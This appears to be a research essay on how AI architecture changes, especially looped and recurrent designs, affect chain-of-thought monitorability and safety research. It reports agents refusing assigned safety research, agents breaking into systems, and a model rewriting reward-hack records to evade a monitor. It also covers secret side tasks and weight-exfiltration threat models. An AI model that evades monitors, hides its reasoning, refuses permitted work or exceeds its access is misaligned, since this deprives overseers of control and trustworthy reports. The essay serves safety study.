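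To calculate the depth, they break the model into simple operations on one or two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added at the same time. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of nine. The first hidden layer multiplies and sets negative numbers to zero, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and sets negatives to zero, which takes four. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three.

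Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest possible way of computing the same result. Nobody can find that for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on depth. The limit is 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the weights, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high, so making ordinary transformers bigger adds depth fairly slowly.

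The result depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a rule. A written step counts as readable if the model learned its tokens from material people can understand, and if developers haven't since added tokens with no human meaning or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a step, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training begins, but the measure will miss a chain of thought that becomes illegible later.

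For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where D is the number of entries in each token's vector, T is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17, or 82. A looped model's depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops.

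| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 5,248 |
| 32 layers, looped eight times | 20,992 |
| 64 layers, with 1,000 unwritten "thoughts" in a row | 5,248,000 |

The first two designs have the same depth. Eight loops would make the 32-layer model deeper than any open-weight reasoning model, since Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000. The last design feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token, so its unwritten reasoning can continue through the whole chain.

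Recurrent layers also add depth, because information can pass from token to token without becoming text. In a classic recurrent network, a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of at least 100,000 unwritten steps. Gated DeltaNet, which many hybrids use, adds much less depth because its updates are linear, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as in a long sum. Even so, Redwood finds that Kimi-K3, which uses it, has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and considers this somewhat concerning.

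Opaque serial depth is more useful to a monitoring team than the turnover rate μ. Looping counts only as a changed component, so if μ leaves out changed components, a company could multiply its models' depth by looping them without raising μ. If μ includes changed components, it would rise as much for a new way of encoding position, which adds hardly any depth, as for looping.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

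This became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the outlet that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors that people can't read.

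Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

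OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model used recurrence, and he promised more detail about the architecture later. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

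The factor of two is reassuring because it rules out the most extreme designs, such as a model that reasons for thousands of steps without writing. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could run at most the equivalent of 200, perhaps as 50 layers looped four times. But a doubling is still significant, since Redwood estimates that it would normally take years of scaling up ordinary models. A better-trained model may also do more with the same depth.

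OpenAI then published Astra's system card, a report on the model's safety tests. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's finding that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. OpenAI also reported in the card that Astra violated restrictions less often.

A newer model can break rules less often and still be harder to monitor, and that combination isn't necessarily safer. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the violations, so it misses one. If a newer model breaks a rule in only four tasks but the monitor catches half of them, it misses two. The count of violations could also be too low if evaluators rely on the chain of thought to find them. A drop in violations that evaluators can detect from actions alone is better evidence of improvement.

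| Claim about Astra | Status |
|---|---|
| It uses looping | Reported from an anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it or published the architecture |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Stated by OpenAI's chief scientist, without a figure for either model |
| Its chain of thought reveals less than those of earlier models | Confirmed by OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping caused the decline | Not established |

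On the last point, Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks public evidence is consistent with extra depth being a significant factor. Outsiders can't settle the question from Astra alone, because OpenAI changed the model's training and capabilities at the same time. Pachocki had already said that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and OpenAI published evidence for this two months later.

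### Better prediction means less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affect monitorability, which it measures indirectly in two ways.

The first measure is how well a model reasons when it can't write a chain of thought. Researchers can express this as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the longest tasks the model can complete without written reasoning. The second measure is controllability, which OpenAI had earlier studied as a model's ability to change its chain of thought in ways that make it less useful to a monitor.

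Lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase controllability. The architectural result fits the theory of opaque serial depth, since a model that can take more steps between tokens has fewer left to write down. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and a model that can reason without writing may still write out its reasoning. But the company concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

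Loss probably matters because predicting text often requires calculation that the text doesn't show. If a training text contains "17 × 24 = 408", the model has to work out the product before it writes anything after the equals sign in order to give 408 a high probability. Proofs and computer programs often record only the result of work the writer did elsewhere. A model that predicts these results better has usually learned to do more calculation in a single pass.

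draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower loss can do more without a chain of thought, even after fine-tuning. This is a correlation, and newer models differ in many other ways, but the mechanism is plausible and OpenAI's study points in the same direction.

The link also helps explain the timing of Astra's decline. Mowshowitz notes that while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, almost all its progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Those models became more capable largely by writing more, which gave monitors more to read. Pretraining loss then fell sharply in 2026. On this evidence, Astra would probably have been harder to monitor than its predecessors even with an ordinary architecture.

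Architectural lock-in therefore offers less protection than it seems. A company could keep the 2017 layout and still lose much of the value of monitoring chains of thought by training on better data or with more compute. Measuring opaque serial depth wouldn't reveal the loss, because models with the same layers have the same depth however well they predict text.

Separating the effect of architecture from that of better prediction would take a controlled comparison. Suppose an ordinary model and a looped model have equal loss, and that without writing out their reasoning, the ordinary model can do tasks that take people four minutes and the looped model can do tasks that take five. The extra minute is then due to the architecture. If a later ordinary model with lower loss can do eight-minute tasks, its four-minute gain over the first ordinary model is due to better prediction. Companies could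 publish figures like these without fully revealing their designs.

Monitorability is also declining more broadly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable weakened in AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models, some faster than AISI had expected.

Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose written reasoning had become less informative. However, different kinds of training had caused the loss in those models, so the results don't show whether the method would work as well on a model that has less need to write because its architecture is deeper.

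### Are loops worse than layers?

Some researchers see no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of equal depth. A 32-layer model looped twice can carry out as many consecutive unwritten steps as a 64-layer model. The looped model may even be slightly less capable of hidden reasoning, because both passes use the same weights.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a looped model carries out several reasoning steps internally and writes one token to summarise them. If each token covered ten steps, a chain of 100 steps would leave ten tokens to read. But ordinary pretraining doesn't directly teach a model the hidden steps, so the model may not easily learn to work this way.

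The best experimental evidence comes from Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang's *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They gave models questions with and without helpful information, such as a user's correct guess at the answer. A monitor then judged whether the models acknowledged relying on that information in their chain of thought.

The score adjusts for questions the model could have answered without the hint. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. So at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on the hint. If the monitor detects reliance on the hint in 30% of all correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

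Wang and colleagues then changed the number of loops in two finished Ouro models, which normally use four. The clearest declines came in stress tests, in which they instructed the models not to reveal the hint. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion weights, under one version of that instruction:

| Subject | Monitorability with four loops | With eight loops |
|---|---|---|
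| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five sets of questions showed either little change or a different pattern. Accuracy mostly held up with eight loops, so the extra loops hadn't simply broken the models. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were consistently harder to monitor. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in their training data and methods. All the models were far smaller than Astra.

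These results support the view that depth matters more than whether it comes from loops or layers. They also illustrate the main objection to looping, that loops are easier to add. To double the depth of an ordinary transformer, a developer normally has to train a new model with twice as many layers, which is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues doubled the depth of Ouro by changing a setting. A company under pressure from competitors could do the same to a model that had already passed its safety tests.

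How serious this is depends on whether more loops make models better. So far, extra loops have brought rapidly diminishing returns. Ouro's accuracy stayed about the same with eight loops, so a company has little reason to pay for them. If someone finds a way to make dozens of loops worthwhile in a large model, the objection will become much stronger.

A looped model probably deserves no more suspicion than an ordinary model of equal depth, but a company could more easily break a promise about the looped model's depth. Redwood recommends tracking the greatest depth a company uses in practice and considering how deep the system could easily go. For a looped model, the company would need to disclose how many loops it used in training and how many it allows in use.

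### Depth limits for automated searches

AI systems that search for new architectures could make models' reasoning harder to monitor without anyone intending it. They usually score designs on loss, benchmark results and speed. A design that does more reasoning between tokens may do well on all three, and the score would not penalize it for being harder to monitor.

Developers could limit the depth of the designs that a search considers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that calculates an upper bound on the depth of any neural network. The search could run it on each proposed design and reject those whose bound exceeds a chosen limit before training them. This would take much less compute than training every candidate and testing how well a monitor can follow its reasoning.

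The limit would need human review because the measure of depth is sometimes wrong. Redwood found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth largely because of long chains of very small calculations, which Redwood regards as a flaw in its definition of depth and not a real danger. A strict limit might therefore exclude a harmless design. It also wouldn't stop models from learning to reason more within the permitted depth, so developers would still have to test what each new model can do without written reasoning.

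## Whether safety research can keep up with changing architectures

When an architecture changes, safety researchers have to retest models, adapt their tools and check whether earlier safety arguments still apply. They can keep up only if they learn faster than new architectures make their knowledge obsolete.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Let K be the stock of usable safety knowledge, R the amount researchers add each year, and δ the share that stops applying each year because architectures change. Then

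yearly change in K = R − δK.

The stock stops growing when losses equal new work, at K = R/δ. Suppose a major change comes every eight years and makes 40% of the stock useless. The average yearly loss rate, δ, is then 0.4/8, or 0.05. This is the same rate, μ(1 − q), that sets the half-life of interpretability tools. If researchers add 10 units a year, the stock levels off at 200 units.

If automation makes both safety research and architectural change ten times as fast, researchers add 100 units a year but lose half the stock each year, so it still levels off at 200. By then the models are far more capable, and the same stock may no longer be enough. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the model as the company's best-aligned so far, but riskier than earlier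 ones because it can do more. The company concluded that progress on safety measures has to accelerate just to keep risk low.

Faster research on both sides still helps a young field well below its ceiling. Its stock would grow from 50 units to 181 in three years at the fast pace, but only to 71 at the slow one.

Automation may not speed up safety research and architectural change equally. If safety research became three times as fast and architectural change ten times as fast, the stock of safety knowledge would level off at 60. With the multiples reversed, it would level off at about 670. One reason to fear the lower figure is that, as *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues, current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. A new architecture's loss is much easier to measure than its safety. On the other hand, scarce chips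 and long full-size tests probably slow new architectures more than they slow most safety research. These causes of lock-in protect safety knowledge, so a company that overcomes them loses some of that protection.

### What carries over to a new design

A single δ hides large differences between kinds of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Usually carries over | Often needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Ways a misaligned AI could cause harm | Assumptions about what it can do unnoticed |
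| Evaluations | Tasks and scoring code | Results, and sometimes what a score means |
| Training methods | Ways of giving feedback | Evidence that good behaviour extends to new situations |
| Safety cases | Security measures, checks on training tasks | Arguments from hidden reasoning or from earlier models |
| Datasets | Prompts, labels, examples of misbehaviour | Recordings of internal activity |
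| Staff skill | Designing experiments, tracing causes | Familiarity with particular components |

Threat models remain useful when architectures change because they mostly concern what an AI has access to. Anthropic's include an AI deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding backdoors in code, and copying its own weights to an outside server. Any capable AI with the right access could try these, whatever its architecture. But a new architecture can add threats. For example, agents that exchanged internal vectors instead of text could coordinate in ways people can't read.

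An evaluation may still run on a new architecture but be less informative. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well on mathematics problems, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. A model that reasoned mostly in internal vectors could easily pass the same test, but the result would reveal little about its reasoning.

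The history of training methods is more encouraging. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train small networks to play Atari games and to make a simulated robot do backflips. By 2022, OpenAI was using the same basic method to make transformers follow instructions. But evidence that a trained model behaves well in situations its training didn't cover may not carry over to a new architecture. Pachocki gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems in ways that went against the spirit of their training. Each new design could generalise differently, and Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory to predict how.

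Reusing datasets can pass unwanted habits from older models to a new architecture. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning, so a model with a new architecture could learn to do the same from such transcripts.

### One safety case, claim by claim

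A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview is close to one, and a central part of it depends on the architecture.

Anthropic argues that the model has to work out anything it doesn't write down within single forward passes (one run through the layers for each token), which limits how sophisticated its hidden reasoning can be. This is a weaker claim than that the model writes down everything relevant. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems when it writes out its reasoning. Meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" also helps slightly by giving it extra forward passes, but it can use these only for calculations that run almost entirely in parallel.

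A design that passed internal vectors from one token to the next would remove the basis for this argument. It would affect other claims less.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Main support | If a new design could reason at length without writing |
|---|---|---|
| Complex hidden plans are difficult | Limits of a single forward pass | Loses its support |
| Hidden, consistent misaligned goals are unlikely | Earlier models showed no sign of them | Much weaker |
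| Monitoring of training reveals most cheating | It detected about 90% of the reward hacks tested | Needs retesting |
| Training tasks don't encourage power-seeking | 99.7% of tasks scored 18 out of 100 or less in an automated review | Holds if the tasks stay the same |

(A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended.)

Anthropic expects that a model trying to copy itself to an outside server would have to show this plainly in its written reasoning, where a monitor could detect it. The monitor would be much less useful if the model could plan without writing its reasoning down. By August, the company had made the absence of strong covert abilities the first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in a review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

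The case can also weaken while the architecture stays the same. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave less weight than before to its experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was unusually large. It expects to redo the analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusions.

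### Studying the systems that exist

Researchers who expect their knowledge to go out of date can focus on today's systems anyway, look for principles that still hold when architectures change, or hand the research to AI.

Christiano's 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* argued for doing safety research on today's kind of systems. "Prosaic" AI is built with roughly known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano argued that such AI might reach human-level ability, and might do so soon, which would leave little time to prepare. Researchers can also experiment on it now, while they can only speculate about an unknown successor.

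A different paradigm could make much of the work useless, as Steven Byrnes expects, but how much this matters depends on how soon the danger comes. If half of all safety knowledge stops applying each year, only an eighth of today's findings will still be useful in three years. Someone who thinks the most dangerous systems will arrive in 2027 should therefore worry much less about this decay than someone who expects them in 2035. Training with human feedback also carried over from Atari games to language models, which suggests that prosaic work can outlast the systems it began with.

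### Principles that hold for any agent

Agent foundations is a field that studies ideal agents mathematically, without assuming a particular architecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work.

A simple example is the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and being switched off at 0, and there is a 30% chance that people will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 7. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 unit of value, it expects 9, so it does. This holds whether the agent uses attention, state-space layers or no neural network at all.

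One proposed solution is to give the agent a utility of 10 for being switched off. The agent then expects 10 if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch. But *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, shows that such solutions leave gaps. For example, the agent has no reason to repair a broken switch.

Results like these have a δ close to zero because a proof stays true when the layers change. They are also slow to produce and hard to apply. A trained network may not maximise anything as neatly as the agent in the example, and applying the proof requires identifying the network's objective, which takes tools that depend on the architecture. In 2024 MIRI itself shifted its focus to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Agent foundations is probably more useful for predicting which problems will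 recur than for fixing them in a particular model.

### Handing the research to AI

If architectures change too fast for human safety researchers to keep up, AI could do the safety research as well. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years. It disbanded the team in 2024, but Pachocki now lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, among OpenAI's top priorities.

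虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece, calls this circular because Pachocki admits that people don't understand these systems and that monitoring their written reasoning is becoming less reliable, yet proposes to use such a system to solve the problem. The article concedes that scientists have often used tools they didn't understand. A stronger reply to this objection is that people don't have to trust a researcher whose results they can check. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's 2023 team, argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

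A computer can score some safety tests, such as attempts to evade a monitor, so AI could run them on every new architecture. In one such test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks so that a monitor would be less likely to notice them. When the model had one attempt, the monitor still detected every type of hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

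Capability gains are much easier to check than many of the safety results that matter most, such as showing that no serious weakness remains. If an old architecture answers 60% of questions correctly and a new one answers 65%, testing each model on about 1,500 questions would usually be enough to detect the difference. To show with 95% confidence that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a million, a company would need about three million tasks without a single case of sabotage. Even that would prove little if the model could tell that it was being tested. Automation may therefore speed up the search for new architectures more than the work of making them safe.

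Human checkers could also become the bottleneck. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and leave less time to review them. If automated researchers produced 200 safety findings a month and people could check only 20, the other 180 would have to wait or be used unchecked.

AI systems may also be unwilling to do safety research. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic asked a group of agents to find training data that could cause misalignment and would probably escape human reviewers. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. Others followed, and the group refused to continue. A human supervisor found out three days later, after noticing slow progress. If the agents had kept working but deliberately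 done the research badly, the supervisor might not have noticed.

Agents also still need help with longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers rarely handed off high-level planning. AI can therefore already help with routine safety research, but it isn't ready to decide which safety questions matter for an unfamiliar architecture.

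### Disclosure and depth limits

Companies could also give safety researchers more warning of a change in architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that they publish the rough opaque serial depth of their most capable models. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has spent heavily on it.

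An outside evaluator would check the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, because interviews with employees and a way for them to report false claims might be enough. This partly answers the objection that disclosure would give away trade secrets, though Redwood accepts that companies would have to reveal some of them.

Measuring depth alone could miss agents that communicate in internal vectors, so the proposal also covers communication between models. It also suggests comparing a design's performance gain without written reasoning to its overall gain. If past models gained two points overall for every point they gained without written reasoning, a design that gained four points overall and six without it would stand out, and outsiders could ask why.

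The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, all else equal, until interpretability offers similar insight. This advice is sensible but easy to abandon, because a company normally considers a deeper design when it has other advantages. Redwood wants each company to publish its policy on trading performance against monitorability, including the evidence it would need before accepting a riskier design. Outsiders could then at least see when a company had broken its policy.

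### Running old and new designs side by side

A company could keep using its old architecture while researchers study the new one. The researchers could compare the two on the same tasks, adapt their tools to the new architecture, and use the familiar model to monitor the new one.

An overlap costs money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year running its models and a new architecture would halve that. Keeping all the work on the old design for six more months would cost $2.5 billion in lost savings. Moving the least sensitive half of the work immediately would reduce the cost to $1.25 billion.

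The order of adoption matters as much as the length of the overlap. Companies usually try new models on their own staff first, but models used internally can reach training code and safety research. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before giving customers access, and later acknowledged that it hadn't known at the time how risky the model was. With a new architecture, it may be safer to start with isolated tests and give the model access to the company's own research systems last.

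### Pachocki's case for slowing down

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki argues for controlling the overall pace of AI development. The essay describes AI as "grown more than designed" because developers repeat a simple training step a vast number of times and then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. Pachocki expects AI to play a growing part in its own development and thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

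Pachocki recommends both directing automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and coordinating to slow development when confidence in safety falls behind. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems.

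Slowing all AI progress may help safety less than it seems. Pachocki says that progress in alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress. For example, reasoning models made it possible to monitor chains of thought. If a slowdown halved both R and δ, the stock of safety knowledge would settle at the same level as before, though people would have more time before models outgrew it. A slowdown that delayed new architectures but left plenty of chips for safety experiments would help more.

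Competition is the larger difficulty. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI published the essay on the day it reported that its agents were doing several times as much work as its human researchers. 虎嗅网 argues that a company that wants to stay ahead while everyone slows down will try to stay ahead but won't slow down, and that a general slowdown would stop Chinese companies from catching up. The second objection is a serious obstacle to any agreement that freezes companies' relative positions, but it is weaker against a shared limit on hard-to-monitor architectures, because companies that are behind could still improve their models within that limit.

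### Designs that are easier to understand

A new architecture could also make safety research easier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits that performed simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in code with the matching quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss.

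These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, partly because GPUs can't skip scattered zeros efficiently. Lock-in can therefore block designs that are easier to understand as well as designs that are more capable. AI agents that write kernels or design chips could help both kinds of design.

In the stock model, switching to a design that is easier to study could make up for the knowledge lost in the switch. Suppose the switch cuts the stock from 200 to 120 but lets researchers learn twice as fast. With δ still at 0.05, the stock would pass 200 again in the seventh year and eventually approach 400, provided later designs were equally easy to study.

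Developers could direct automated searches toward such designs by scoring the size of a model's circuits along with its loss. But a search can improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In 2022, Anthropic changed one function in a transformer's feed-forward layers, and the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35% to 60%. *Softmax Linear Units*, which describes the experiment, warns that the change may have made some features clearer by hiding others. To check whether a better score reflects a model that is easier to understand, researchers could keep some tests out of the search. For example, they could plant a behaviour in the finished model and see whether an investigator can find it.
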